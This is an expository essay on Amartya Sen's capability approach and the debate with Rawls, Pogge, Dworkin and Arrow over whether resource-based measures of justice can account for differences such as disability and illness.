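# Sen's capability approach and resource-based measures of justice: whether a measure must respond to differences between people

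## What a measure of justice is, and why equal goods can leave people unequal

The capability approach is a framework in political philosophy and economics for judging how well people are doing by what they are able to do and be, rather than by what they own or how satisfied they feel. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen introduced it in a 1979 lecture at Stanford University, *Equality of What?*, and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum later built a theory of justice on it. The United Nations Development Programme draws on the approach for its Human Development Reports.

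The capability approach's chief rival is the resource-based view, or resourcism, which holds that a measure of justice should compare people's shares of goods and rights, not what each person can do with them. John Rawls, the American philosopher who wrote *A Theory of Justice* (1971), developed its best-known version. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin and Rawls's former student Thomas Pogge developed their own. Sen objects that people differ in body and mind, in the customs they live under and in where they live, so equal shares can leave them with very unequal lives. Defenders of the resource-based view reply that their measures can account for many of these differences, and that the rest have no place in a theory of justice.

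### Measure and rule

A theory of distributive justice has two parts, which Elizabeth Anderson (2010) calls a metric and a rule in *Justifying the capabilities approach to justice*. The metric, which other writers call the measure or currency of justice, is what the theorist compares between people to judge whether their society treats them fairly. The rule is the pattern in which people ought to hold that thing, such as equal amounts for all, as much as possible for whoever has least, or enough for everyone to reach a set level. The last of these, called a threshold view or sufficientarianism, allows inequality above that level.

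Suppose two people could have either 10 and 1 or 3 and 2. Anyone who wants the largest total will choose the first arrangement, because 11 is more than 5. Anyone who gives priority to the worst off will choose the second, because 2 is more than 1, and so will a strict egalitarian. A threshold theorist who sets the level at 1 can accept either, but one who sets it at 2 must choose the second. Sen, who uses these figures, objects that people who give absolute priority to the worst off would prefer 3 and 2 to 4 and 1 just as firmly, although the better-off person would then lose only 1 instead of 7. These rules leave open what the figures count, which could be units of happiness, thousands of dollars, or kilometres a person can cover in a day. Sen and Rawls disagree about what they should count.

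Readers often confuse the measure with the rule. Economists, for instance, commonly thought Rawls wanted to make the worst-off person as happy as possible, although he applies his rule to goods. *Functionings and Capabilities*, a survey of the formal literature by Basu and López-Calva (2002), describes how the economist Carmen Herrero applies Rawls's rule to capabilities instead. Writers who share a measure can also differ over the rule. Sen argued in 1979 for equality of certain basic capabilities, while Nussbaum wants governments to bring everyone up to a threshold in each capability on a list that she derives from human dignity.

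For much the same reason, Robeyns (2017), in *Wellbeing, Freedom and Social Justice*, warns against comparing Rawls's theory with the capability approach in general. The approach supplies a way of comparing people, and only a finished theory such as Nussbaum's is comparable to Rawls's. Valentini (2011), reviewing *Measuring Justice*, reports that Sen offers capability as a replacement for only one component of Rawls's theory, the comparison of people's overall advantage, and does not expect it to replace Rawls's special protection for liberty or his demand for fair procedures.

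### Welfare

The oldest of the three main candidates for the measure is welfare, or utility, understood as a person's pleasure or the satisfaction of her desires. Utilitarians add up everyone's utility and favour whatever produces the greatest sum, so the only fact they need about each person is her level of utility. Sen and Williams (1982), in *Utilitarianism and beyond*, thought this a remarkably thin view of people, in which they count as individuals no more than petrol tanks do in a study of a country's fuel consumption.

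Still, goods matter to people for what they get out of them, and welfare at least tracks that. Rawls objected to welfare measures on two grounds. They count every pleasure, including the pleasure some people take in others having less liberty. They also favour people with expensive tastes, since a government trying to make everyone equally satisfied would have to spend most on whoever is hardest to please. Sen, who agrees with Rawls on this much, describes people who must be "deluged in champagne and buried in caviar" before they feel as content as others do after a sandwich and a beer.

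### Rawls's primary goods

Rawls's theory has two principles. The first gives each person an equal right to the most extensive set of basic liberties that everyone can have together. The second permits social and economic inequalities only if they attach to positions open to all under fair equality of opportunity and work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. The requirement about the least advantaged is called the difference principle. The first principle takes priority over the second, so a society may not restrict anyone's freedom of conscience to raise the incomes of its poor. Within the second principle, fair opportunity takes priority over the difference principle.

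To apply the difference principle, we need to know who the least advantaged are, and Rawls identifies them by their share of what he calls primary goods. In his essay in Sen and Williams's volume, he lists five kinds: the basic liberties; freedom of movement and choice of occupation; the powers that go with offices and positions of responsibility; income and wealth; and the social bases of self-respect, which are the features of institutions that citizens normally need to have a lively sense of their own worth. In a just society everyone has the same liberties and the same fair opportunity, so citizens can differ only in the last three. In what Rawls calls the simplest form of the principle, only income and wealth count, and the least advantaged are the people with the poorest prospects of both over a complete life. He starts from an equal division, and departures from it must be justified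 by a gain to the worst off.

Rawls chose these goods partly because free people need some of the same things even though he does not expect them to agree on one ideal of how to live. A nun and a racing driver, for example, both need liberty to make up their minds and money to carry out their decisions. In 1971 he described primary goods as things that any rational person would want. By 1982 he based them on a conception of citizens as able to honour fair terms of cooperation and to form, revise and pursue a view of the good life. On this later account, a survey of what people happen to want would not establish the list.

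Primary goods can also be observed publicly. An official can find out whether the law protects free worship, or roughly what a household earns, without knowing what anyone thinks or feels. Rawls uses the measure only to judge a society's main institutions, and he accepts that doctors may compare patients, or teachers pupils, on some other basis.

Rawls also holds people responsible for their tastes. He imagines one person who is satisfied with milk, bread and beans, and another who is distraught without expensive wines and exotic dishes. Equal incomes leave the second less satisfied, but Rawls sees no injustice in that. He argues that people help form their tastes and can fit them to the income they could reasonably expect, so it would be unfair to give the frugal person less in order to spare the other the results of poor foresight. On his view, society is responsible for securing fair shares,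 and citizens are responsible for adjusting their aims to the shares they receive. A desire, however strong, creates no claim of justice, meaning a demand that society may rightly make others meet. Rawls compares this to religious toleration, under which sincerely detesting another faith gives nobody a right to suppress it.

This argument depends, as Rawls acknowledges, on people's power to revise their ends. It is strong when applied to a taste for expensive wine, but much weaker when applied to a person who cannot climb stairs, because she did not cultivate the difficulty and cannot adjust it to her income. Sen's criticism starts from cases like hers.

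### Functioning, capability and conversion

Sen calls something a person does or is a functioning, such as being well nourished, moving about, reading, or taking part in the life of the community. In *The Concept of Development*, Sen (1988) distinguishes functionings from the characteristics of goods. A loaf contains the same calories whoever eats it, but nourishment is a condition of the eater, so two people with different metabolic rates who eat the same food may be differently nourished.

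A capability is a person's real opportunity to achieve a functioning, as opposed to one that exists only in law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) gives the example of a woman who has the right to vote but lives 200 kilometres from the nearest polling station and has no means of transport. A person's capability set is all the combinations of functionings open to them. Which functionings a person can achieve together matters as much as which they can achieve singly. A poor single parent may be able to take a job that feeds her children, or to stay at home and look after them, but not both.

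Sen considers the whole set of lives a person could live, even though they can live only one, because people in the same condition may have had different options. In his example, someone who fasts and someone too poor to buy food may be equally undernourished, but the person who fasts could have eaten.

Conversion is the turning of goods into functionings. Sen gave the process a notation in 1985, which Basu and López-Calva set out step by step. Let x stand for the bundle of goods a person has. A function c turns the bundle into its characteristics, as bread into calories. A function f stands for the person's own way of using those characteristics, and the result, b, is the list of functionings she achieves:

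b = f(c(x))

The function c is the same for everybody, while f varies from person to person. Each person also has some choice of f, since she can eat the bread, share it or let it go stale. The feasible ways of using a given bundle x determine every b she could reach with it. Her capability set contains every b she could reach with x or with any other bundle she could have obtained, for instance by exchange.

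Suppose two neighbours own the same goods, including identical bicycles. Their goods x are the same, and so are the characteristics c(x) of those goods, which include the bicycle's power to carry a rider faster than she could walk. One neighbour learned to ride as a child, so her capability set includes riding to work, riding for pleasure, and staying at home. The other has a disorder of balance and cannot use his bicycle to get anywhere. Both could sell their bicycles for the same price. Anyone who compares only their goods will find them equal, although her set contains a way of getting about that his does not.

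The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts conversion factors into personal, social and environmental ones. A healthy woman gets little mobility from a bicycle where custom forbids women to ride, or where there are no decent roads. Sen's notation represents all of these factors with the letter f, which makes f look like a fact about the person, but a new road can change her f without any change in her. A government can therefore enlarge her capability set either by giving her more goods or by changing the conditions in which she uses the ones she has.

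Capability sets are hard to compare. If one person's set contains everything in another's and more, she is at least as well placed, but often neither set contains the other, and then someone has to decide how much each functioning matters. Sen thinks a partial ranking will often be enough. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* gives the example of people who disagree about how much literacy matters relative to health. Some give a unit of literacy half the weight of a unit of health and others as little as a fifth, but they can all agree that one unit of literacy with two of health is better than two of literacy with one of health. Rawls faces a milder version of this problem, since someone must weigh income against office and self-respect. He avoids it in the simplest form of his principle by counting only money.

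### Five sources of variation

In *Development as Freedom* (1999) Sen listed five sources of variation between a person's income and the advantage she gets from it.

1. Personal differences. Illness, disability, age and sex all affect what a person needs. Someone with intestinal parasites needs more food than other people do, and someone without a leg needs a prosthesis. Extra money cannot fully make up for some conditions, blindness among them.
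2. Environment. Climate, disease and pollution impose costs of their own, such as heating and warm clothes.
3. Social climate. Much depends on public services such as schooling and security, and on how classes and ethnic groups get on with one another.
4. Conventions of the community. What people must own in order to hold their heads up varies from place to place. The anthropologist Bronisław Malinowski found that to call a Trobriand Islander a "man with no food" was among the gravest of insults, so that food there was a matter of dignity as well as diet.
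5. Distribution in the family. A household's income does not reveal how its members share it.

These differences do not all count equally against resource-based measures. Illness, climate and convention affect conversion, meaning what a person can do with a given set of goods. But a daughter whose brothers get most of the food has fewer goods than they do, and a resource theorist who counts goods by person rather than by household can register her disadvantage without conceding anything to Sen. Much the same is true of schools and policing, provided the theorist's list of goods includes what the state supplies as well as private income.

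### Two senses of "resources"

Part of the disagreement is about what "resources" means. Anderson uses the word for goods external to the person, such as income, job opportunities and legal rights, and contrasts them with states of the person, such as health, literacy and mobility. Rawls's primary goods are resources in this sense, and so are the goods Pogge thinks a theory of justice should compare. Dworkin, who would base how much disabled people receive on the insurance people would have bought against disability, uses the word more broadly and counts health, strength and talent as personal resources. If a blind woman and a sighted woman have the same income, their resources are equal as Rawls and Pogge count them, but unequal as Dworkin does. When Sen says that equal resources leave people unequal, Dworkin can therefore agree about external goods and deny that this is an objection to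 his own theory.

The meaning of "resources" can be stretched only so far. The economist John Roemer showed in 1986 that, on one interpretation of what resources are, equality of resources is indistinguishable from equality of welfare, the measure that resource theorists set out to replace. Valentini asks whether philosophers have overstated the contrast between primary goods and capabilities, and cites the philosopher Norman Daniels's view that, for health, a careful theory of either kind covers virtually the same ground. That is plausible because health depends heavily on medical care, which a government can supply like other goods. But the dispute is not only about words. A custom that keeps women off bicycles is harder to classify, because it is neither a possession nor a trait of anybody's body. It therefore appears on neither Rawls's list nor Dworkin's, yet it shrinks a woman's capability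 set just as a disorder of balance would.

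## The wheelchair user: Sen's argument of 1979

The central example in *Equality of What?* is an imaginary disabled man who gets half as much utility from any income as an able-bodied man would. Sen does not name the man's condition, but it limits how he moves about, so we can picture a wheelchair user. Sen examines three accounts of equality (the utilitarian one, equality of total utility, and Rawls's) and asks what this man would receive under each.

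Sen begins by distinguishing two ways to criticise a moral principle, besides asking whether it sounds right. A "case-implication critique" applies the principle to a particular case where its results are stark, to see whether we can accept them. A "prior-principle critique" tests whether the principle is consistent with another that the critic takes to be more basic. Rawls had argued against utilitarianism mostly in the second, more abstract way. He imagined people choosing rules for their society in an "original position", where nobody knows which member of the society he will be, and held that they would not choose to maximise the sum of utility. Sen finds it very unclear what people would choose there. He relies mainly on the case of the disabled man, though he also makes a prior-principle critique of Rawls.

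### Dividing a fixed income

Sen starts with what he calls the pure distribution problem. A government has a fixed amount to share out, each person gets utility only from his own share, and each extra unit adds less utility than the one before. Sen gives no formula for his two men's utility, but square roots meet these conditions. Suppose the able-bodied man's utility is √x when his income is x, the disabled man's is ½√y when his income is y, and their total income is 200 units.

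With 100 units each, the able-bodied man has a utility of 10 and the disabled man 5, which makes 15 in total. One more unit would add about 0.05 to the utility of the able-bodied man and only half as much to that of the disabled man. A utilitarian therefore moves income from the disabled man to the able-bodied one, and stops only when another unit would do both of them the same good:

1/(2√x) = 1/(4√y), so √x = 2√y, and x = 4y

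The able-bodied man ends up with 160 units and the disabled man with 40. Total utility has risen from 15 to about 15.8, while the disabled man's utility has fallen from 5 to about 3.2. He is "doubly worse off", in Sen's words, because he gets less utility from the same number of units and also has fewer units.

Utilitarians do not regard this as unequal treatment. The philosopher Richard Hare argued that giving equal weight to everyone's equal interests leads to utilitarianism, and in the final division one more unit is worth the same to either man. Sen replies that this is equality only at the margin. If everyone had the same utility function, equalising the worth of the last unit would also equalise total utility, which he calls "egalitarianism by serendipity". When people differ, equal weight could mean that the last unit is worth the same to each person or that each has the same total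 utility, and Hare's formula is compatible with both.

Sen acknowledges that someone with low total utility may still gain a lot from extra income. Suppose the disabled man's utility were 2√y − 15, perhaps because money for a good wheelchair would transform an otherwise miserable life. With 100 units he would still have a utility of 5 against the other man's 10, but an extra unit would raise his utility twice as much as the other man's, so a utilitarian would give him the 160. Sen's complaint therefore applies only to people who are worse off in both total and marginal utility. He claims that nothing in utilitarianism guarantees that disabled people will avoid this position, but he does not estimate how many are in it.

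Sen specifies that utility must be a fact about the person, such as how much pleasure he feels. A utilitarian could avoid the problem by declaring that income given to the disabled man counts for more, but then "utility" would be only a name for moral importance. Sen also does not assume that the disabled man's claim must override every other. Anyone who gives some weight to how badly off a person is, as well as to how much he would gain, has already left utilitarianism, which gives weight only to the gain.

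### Rawls's principle and the contented man

Sen writes that the difference principle would give the disabled man "neither more nor less" on account of his disability. When the total is fixed and only income counts, making the smallest share as large as possible gives each person 100 units. His lower utility does not affect his share, because Rawls does not measure utility, and neither does his difficulty in getting about, because it is not a shortage of primary goods.

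Lowry (2018), in *Sen's Capability Critique*, traces this result to Rawls's assumption that everybody's physical and mental abilities fall within the normal range. Rawls distinguished having a liberty from what that liberty is worth to a person, which depends on her means of using it. A rich woman's freedom of movement is worth more than a poor woman's because she can afford better ways to travel. In private life, Rawls judges the worth of people's liberties by their income and wealth, because money helps with almost any aim. That inference is sound only if a given sum does as much for one person as for another, and Rawls relies on his assumption to secure this. The assumption is false for a wheelchair user who has the same income as her neighbour but far fewer ways to travel, and comparing their incomes does not reveal the difference. Lowry observes that a theory must be able to register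 an inequality before anyone can use it to ask whether the inequality is unfair.

Rawls had already defended setting such cases aside, arguing that the pity and anxiety they arouse can distract our moral judgement. Sen answers that hard cases do exist, and that leaving them out for fear of making a mistake may guarantee the opposite mistake. He also argues that the problem extends beyond hard cases, since people's needs differ across the whole population. Judging advantage by primary goods alone, he says, leads to "a partially blind morality".

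Equalizing the two men's total utility would treat the disabled man much better than the utilitarian division does. It would reverse that division, giving him 160 units and the able-bodied man 40, which leaves each with a utility of about 6.3. Giving absolute priority to whoever has the least utility leads to the same division. Sen's general objection to that priority is that it ignores how many people must lose for the sake of one. Its defenders cannot confine it to conflicts between two people, because Sen had proved that, under two standard conditions on such rankings, anyone who gives the worse-off person priority over one other person must also do so when a million others would lose.

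The decisive objection in the disabled man's case, however, is different. Suppose he is cheerful by nature, expects little from life, or believes he will be rewarded in heaven, and that this raises his utility by 5 units whatever his income. With 100 units of income he now has a utility of 10, the same as the able-bodied man. An egalitarian about total utility no longer has any reason to give him more than an equal share. A utilitarian will still give him only 40 units, because his cheerfulness does not change how much utility he gets from an extra unit of income. His primary goods are also unchanged.

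Sen concludes that no mixture of the three accounts is adequate. The contented man gains less than others from extra income, has as much utility as they do, and has as many primary goods, so none of the accounts gives him a claim to more, and neither does any combination of them. If we still think that others should help with his disability, the reason must be some fact about him that all three leave out. A strict welfarist can reply that a man who is truly as satisfied as everyone else needs no help, and Sen offers no argument that would persuade someone who still believes this after considering the case. His argument relies on most people thinking that a cheerful man who cannot get up the steps of the town hall still lacks something.

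### The charge of fetishism

Sen argues that the man lacks the ability to do certain basic things, in his case to move about. Rawls misses this because he treats goods as if they were advantage, when advantage is "a relationship between persons and goods". Sen calls this an element of "fetishism". Welfare measures avoid it, since utilitarians value income only for what it does for people, but they judge that by its effect on a person's state of mind. Sen looks instead at states such as a person's nourishment, as distinct from her food or her enjoyment of it. The philosopher G. A. Cohen named these states "midfare" because they come after goods and before utility.

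Sen proposes "basic capability equality". His examples of basic capabilities are the ability to move about, the ability to meet one's nutritional needs, the means to be clothed and sheltered, and the power to take part in the social life of the community. He presents this as a natural extension of Rawls's approach. Rawls had explained the importance of primary goods by what people could do with them, but his criteria cover only the goods. They count income rather than what income does, and the social bases of self-respect rather than self-respect itself. Sen grants that this would hardly matter if people were very much alike.

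Sen's proposal is modest in several ways. He admits that weighing one capability against another is a serious problem. Preferences that nearly everyone shares will settle some comparisons, and for the rest he falls back on each society's conventions about what matters most, so the weights will differ between cultures. He does not think that equality of basic capabilities covers all of morality, or even all of equality. For example, a woman who does the same job as men can demand the same pay because the work is the same, without showing that she is worse off than they are. Sen regards the case against the three existing accounts as his main thesis, and says that it would stand even if his own proposal failed.

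Changing the measure helps the disabled man only if it comes with a rule that favours equality or gives priority to people who have little. Sen notes that one could use an index of basic capabilities as utilitarians use utility, judging each claim by how much it would add to the total. If a unit of income buys a wheelchair user half as much mobility as it buys someone else, a government maximising total mobility would send most of the money to the able-bodied man, for the same reason a utilitarian would.

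### Whether justice must redress the disadvantage

Defenders of resource-based measures do not deny that the disabled man is worse off. Kelleher (2013), in *Capabilities versus Resources*, centres his assessment of Sen on this point, although he favours capability measures himself. A resource theorist can agree that basic capabilities matter greatly in anyone's life but deny that a shortfall in them is, as such, a matter of justice. Kelleher attributes to Pogge the idea that justice consists of rules that a government may legitimately enforce, so a claim of justice requires a reason why these particular people must pay or be penalised. The disabled man's case shows that he is disadvantaged but does not provide that reason.

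In *Can the Capability Approach Be Justified?*, Pogge puts the objection more sharply. Sen often points out that equal resources leave people with unequal opportunities because they differ in their ability to use them. Pogge replies that resource theorists already know this and still hold that justice is concerned with the distribution of resources, so repeating the fact "loudly and with raised eyebrows" begs the question. He does recognise claims of justice where social arrangements helped to cause the disability, as when a child is hurt in traffic. For wholly natural differences, he appeals to duties of humanity or solidarity, which can be stringent. He argues that hikers and sailors, for example, have no right to rescue at public expense, but that an affluent society that let them die would be doing something morally intolerable.

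If Pogge is right, Sen's phrase about a partially blind morality is too strong, because only the resource theorist's account of justice ignores the man's condition, and the rest of the theorist's morality may take it into account. The distinction still matters to the man, because a claim of justice is something he can press against his fellow citizens, who wrong him if they refuse. If he can appeal only to their humanity, they may do a great deal for him, but he cannot demand it as his due. In another essay, which Kelleher quotes, Pogge concedes that his view seems "callous (if not cruel)" towards people whose health is poor through no fault of society's. Kelleher thinks Pogge's reply shows that Sen's case is inconclusive and puts the burden of proof on capability theorists, who have to explain who owes the help and why it is reasonable to require it of them. He thinks they have too often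 left this out.

Kelly (2012), in *Equal opportunity, unequal capability*, suspects that the debate may be "overblown" if the point is only that a just distribution of goods must be sensitive to differences in need. But Pogge disputes that point, holding that justice does not require this sensitivity when nature alone causes the differences. The measures diverge only in certain cases. Bernard Williams, reviewing a later book of Sen's in the London Review of Books, remarks that any reasonable measure will give the same answer for malnutrition, disease and ignorance. A disabled man who is also poor and miserable is badly off by every measure. Sen's case divides the theories because he gives the man an ordinary income and then an ordinary level of contentment, leaving only the disability.

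### Means and ends

Sen's prior-principle argument, the charge of fetishism, is less damaging than it sounds. Rawls never thought that money was worth having for its own sake. As Pogge points out, resource theorists choose which goods to count, and how heavily, by asking what human beings generally need to function well. They then apply that standard to everyone, without adjusting it to each person. Williams adds that Sen's complaint that primary goods are only means to freedom can hardly apply to liberty, which is one of Rawls's primary goods.

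Later writers usually drop the word "fetishism" and argue that resources are only means, and that a theory of justice should be concerned with the ends they serve. Anderson, who states the argument most carefully, holds that principles of justice should be stated in terms of ends unless there is good reason to state them in terms of means.

Pogge tries to meet that burden with an example. Two young, single workers do the same job equally well for the same gross wage. Neither wants money for itself, and the tax system should treat them equitably. Yet we may well think that equal taxes do so, and that it would be inequitable to tax one of them less because he is not as good at turning money into things worth doing or being. So something can be a mere means and still be the right thing to distribute fairly. The example is persuasive partly because Pogge does not say why one worker gets less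 from his money. Equal tax seems fair if he manages his money badly, but many people will also find a lower tax bill fair if he has to spend a third of his wage on a wheelchair and adapted transport, which is the kind of case Sen had in mind.

Kelleher gets further by adapting a parable from Sen's book *The Idea of Justice* (2009). Three children quarrel over a flute. Anne is the only one who can play it, Bob is so poor that he has no other toys, and Carla spent months making it. Sen uses the story to show that people can have different but equally serious reasons for claiming the same thing. In Kelleher's version, all three children made the flute together. Each has a claim to part of what they jointly produced, so it seems right for each to have the flute for the same amount of time, even though a flute is only a means to music and Anne would get far more out of it than the others.

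This suggests why a theorist might care about resources without being confused about their value. Resources are what people produce by working together, and on this view a just society divides them fairly among those who contributed. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon thinks an idea like this may explain why Rawls prefers primary goods to capabilities. Pogge extends it to things that nobody produced. Considered in the abstract, a world in which everyone had one working kidney might be better than ours, in which some people have two and others none. But people have claims to their own kidneys, and those claims limit what a government may do to bring such a world about.

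Kelleher thinks the flute example shows that the means-and-ends argument is inconclusive, and he doubts that there is any general presumption of the kind Anderson describes. He does not think the example vindicates the resource-based view. The children's claims rest on fairness and reciprocity, which are important ideals, but nothing in the story rules out others. If only contribution counted, a fourth child who was too ill to help make the flute would have no claim to it, and someone whose disability keeps her from working would have no claim to income.

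The means-and-ends argument can also be turned against capabilities. Pogge observes that being able to eat well or move about is mostly valuable as a means, since people want to move about to get to work or see their friends. If equality in resources is suspect because resources are only instruments, equality in capabilities should be suspect for the same reason. Kaplow (2007), in *Primary Goods, Capabilities, or ... Well-Being?*, generalises the objection. He argues that a theory that judges people's situations by several different means of fulfilment cannot be an ideal theory, because departing from it can generally make everyone better off. Suppose an index gives mobility and schooling equal weight, but everyone in a town would prefer to give up two points of mobility for one of schooling. The trade would make them all better off but lower their scores. Kaplow still sees practical reasons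 for using such measures.

A capability theorist has two replies. The first is to accept the argument, as Peter Vallentyne does in *Capabilities vs. Opportunities for Well-being*. He argues that any functioning, even singing beautifully, can in some circumstances improve a life, so a theory of justice that counts only basic functionings will leave out something relevant. In his view, the best version of the capability approach is a slightly broadened form of the theory that justice concerns people's opportunities for well-being. This reply gives up Sen's short list of basic capabilities, and with it much of the practical appeal of the 1979 proposal.

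Or she may deny that capabilities are merely instrumental. Being well nourished or healthy is part of a good life as well as a means to other things, whereas having an income is never part of a good life in that way. Pogge claims only that such capabilities are "mostly" instrumental, which leaves room for this reply. The reply supports Anderson's presumption, but a presumption can be overridden, and this one often will be where people have jointly produced a good, as with the flute. Anderson also argues that capabilities are a better guide for delivering public services, especially health and education. An education authority can give every school the same budget and number of teachers, but to find out whether a blind pupil is learning to read, it has to look at what that pupil can do.

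## The man with haemophilia: Rawls's replies

Six years before Sen's lecture, the economist Kenneth Arrow asked Rawls whether people with equal incomes are equally well off. Arrow (1973), in *Some Ordinalist-Utilitarian Notes on Rawls's Theory of Justice*, describes a man with haemophilia, an inherited disorder that keeps blood from clotting properly. The man needs about $4,000 worth of treatment a year to be even roughly as safe from bleeding as other people. Suppose that he and a healthy neighbour each earn $10,000. On Rawls's simplest measure, which counts only income and wealth, they are equally well off. But the man has only $6,000 left if he pays for his treatment, and he is in constant danger of bleeding if he goes without it.

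Rawls could insist that the two are equal, which is hard to believe. If he admits that they are not, Arrow argues, he must add health to the list of primary goods to be consistent, and someone must decide how much wealth makes up for how much ill health. One person would give up half his income to be free of the danger, while another would rather keep the money and be careful, so any single rate of exchange will suit some people's preferences better than others'. Economists of Arrow's school held that people's choices reveal which options they prefer but not how much satisfaction they get, which leaves no obvious way to compare one person's satisfaction with another's. Primary goods seemed to make that comparison unnecessary, but adding health would make it necessary again.

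Arrow thinks the difficulty affects any list with more than one good. A list with a single good avoids it, but a utilitarian could also avoid it by judging everyone's satisfaction by income. Arrow does credit Rawls with one advantage, which is that giving priority to the worst off requires only ranking people, whereas adding up their utilities requires a common unit.

Rawls's answer to the general problem, which he kept in the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice* (1999), is that we need a carefully weighted index only for the least advantaged, since it is usually obvious that everyone else has more. To find the weights, we ask which combination of goods it would be rational to prefer from the standpoint of a representative member of that group. Rawls grants that this relies on intuitive estimates. The method may work for weighing income against authority at work, but it is harder to apply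 to health, because the group contains both sick and healthy people, and no single member can represent both.

Another of Arrow's objections suggests why Rawls might not want health on the list of primary goods. If the smallest gain to the worst off outweighs any loss to people above them, a society may have to adopt medical procedures that keep a few patients barely alive, even if the cost reduces everyone else to poverty. This follows only if the measure counts health or satisfaction. If it counts income alone, the patients need not be the worst off, and the difference principle does not require the procedures.

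### Setting illness aside

Rawls's first reply was to postpone the question. In a 1975 essay, published in Portuguese as *Uma concepção kantiana de igualdade* (2007), he assumes that everyone's physical needs and psychological capacities fall within the normal range, so special medical care does not come up. One reason he gives, which Sen later attacked, is that hard cases distract us by arousing pity and anxiety. He adds that such cases may take us beyond the theory of justice, whose first problem concerns people who take a full and active part in society throughout their lives.

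Arrow's man does not fit this description of a hard case. He earns a living and pays his taxes, and people can see that his medical bills are large without pitying him. Rawls also does not regard him as someone with an expensive taste. Arrow had compared him to a man who is desperate without old clarets and plovers' eggs, as if Rawls would have to treat the two alike. But in the same essay Rawls writes that people can control their desires, whereas illnesses perhaps come upon them and give them a claim to medicine and treatment. He leaves medical care out of the theory for the moment, but he already assumes that the sick have a claim that the wine lover lacks.

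In *A Theory of Justice* Rawls also argues that if the difference principle fails for active and cooperating citizens, it would seem to fail in general. That is a good reason to begin with them, but it does not show that a principle that works for them will work for everybody else.

Rawls's second reply came in 1982, in his essay in Sen and Williams's volume. He credits Arrow with the objection and makes what he calls an initial concession, that the difference principle does not allow for special medical needs if income and wealth are the only primary goods that count. He still sets these needs aside, but he now indicates where a solution might be found. He had always imagined people settling the principles of justice in the original position and then applying them in stages, first writing a constitution and then passing laws, with more information at each stage. He suggests deciding how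 much to spend on citizens' ordinary medical needs at the legislative stage, when lawmakers know how often people fall ill or have accidents. If that works, the solution may extend to harder cases.

Rawls writes that if nobody can work out a solution even for citizens within the normal range, "the idea of primary goods may have to be abandoned." In a footnote he says he expects special medical needs to call for something more comprehensive than primary goods, and that Sen's index of basic capabilities might be an essential complement to them. *Political Liberalism* (1993) also starts with citizens within the normal range. Rawls assumes there that all citizens have at least the minimum capacities they need to cooperate over a complete life, and he leaves illness and accident to the legislature, which should aim to restore people to that level.

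### The flexible index

Rawls gave his fullest reply in *Justice as Fairness: A Restatement* (2001), where he takes Sen's objection to be that an index of primary goods is too inflexible to be fair. He says three features make it flexible. First, the parties who choose the principles need only outline the goods, and lawmakers can fill in the details later. Second, income and wealth include benefits the government provides to citizens, such as health care and clean air, as well as personal income and private wealth. Third, the index measures what people in a given social position can expect over a complete life, and those expectations can be equal even when people end up receiving very different amounts.

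Suppose the least advantaged group has 10,000 members, two of whom have haemophilia. Treating both costs $8,000 a year, or 80 cents for each member of the group. If the law guarantees the treatment, everyone in the group can expect the same income, and treatment if they need it. In practice, two people each receive $4,000 worth of care and the rest receive none. The reasoning resembles insurance, on which Dworkin based his theory of what society owes to disabled people.

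Haemophilia is an awkward case for this reasoning because people are born with it. Someone who breaks a leg at forty once had much the same prospects as his neighbours, but the man with haemophilia never did. Rawls's wording allows for this, since he attaches expectations to social positions rather than particular people. The equality then holds between the average prospects of groups, and applies to the man only as a member of one of them.

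The scheme avoids Arrow's dilemma in one respect. It adds health care to the list rather than health, and lawmakers count that care at its estimated cost, so nobody has to decide how much money would make up for a year of bleeding. But this does not tell lawmakers how much care to provide, because moving a dollar from cash benefits to clotting treatment leaves the total unchanged. Rawls tells them to extend medical care until any more of it would worsen the overall prospects of the least advantaged. That limits the total, because beyond some point higher taxes would shrink the economy that funds the benefits, but it does not settle how to divide the total between cash and medical care.

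For that, Rawls uses a different standard, what people need to be free and equal citizens who cooperate over a complete life. Treatment that returns people to normal life is very urgent, while cosmetic medicine is "not offhand a need at all". Other essential spending, on schools, pensions, investment and defence, limits how much can go to medical care. Rawls asks lawmakers to weigh these claims as if they each had to live through every phase of life from childhood to old age. He admits that this gives them guidelines and no precise answer. But this standard does answer Arrow's worry about preferences, because lawmakers can rank treatments by what citizens need without finding out how much each patient minds being ill.

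But they cannot do so without finding out what patients are able to do. To know that haemophilia calls for treatment and a crooked nose usually does not, someone has to look at how each affects a person's ability to work, travel and take part in public life. These abilities are capabilities in Sen's sense. Rawls largely accepts this, and argues that his view has always rested on basic capabilities. The basic capabilities he means are what he calls the two moral powers, the capacity for a sense of justice and the capacity to form, revise and pursue a view of what is worthwhile in life. Political liberties and free speech are on the list of primary goods because people need them to develop the first power. Freedom of conscience and free choice of occupation are there because of the second, and income and wealth are useful for almost any purpose, including the exercise of both powers.

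Rawls still refuses to compare people's capabilities above the minimum. Some citizens, for example, have more of the impartiality and imagination that make a good judge, and they have a better chance of becoming judges. He does not think society needs to measure this difference or adjust anyone's share for it. He thinks people can make what they will of their abilities if education and opportunities are fair, and he doubts that the full range of capabilities can be measured scientifically. Rawls uses capabilities to help explain what goes on the list of primary goods and to identify when someone has fallen below the level of a cooperating citizen. Sen would also use them to compare people above that level.

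### Health care as fair opportunity

Placing medical care under the difference principle is odd, because that principle concerns only the least advantaged, while haemophilia also affects people on middling incomes. Norman Daniels argues instead that society should meet people's health needs in order to protect fair equality of opportunity, which for Rawls takes priority over the difference principle. Lowry quotes Daniels's definition of the "normal opportunity range" in a society as "the array of life plans reasonable persons are likely to develop for themselves". Illness and disability close off some of the plans that a person's talents would otherwise allow, and health care restores them. Rawls adopted the idea in 2001, writing that medical care is among the means of securing fair opportunity and is more than a supplement for people who cannot afford it.

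On this account the haemophiliac has a strong claim to treatment, whatever he earns. Without it he might have to avoid many jobs and might miss long periods of school or work, and treatment lets him pursue most of the plans he would otherwise have to give up. If the public health service supplies his clotting treatment, he keeps his whole $10,000, and the inequality in Arrow's example disappears. Daniels also holds that a society that satisfied Rawls's principles would have better and more fairly distributed health even apart from medicine, because income, education and position at work all affect health. This matters for many diseases but does little for someone with an inherited one.

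Daniels thinks this account and the capability approach largely agree about health. But in his chapter of *Measuring Justice* he aims only to protect normal functioning, not to eliminate all differences in what people can make of their opportunities. If a drug could give an average runner a champion's lungs, his account would not require anyone to pay for it.

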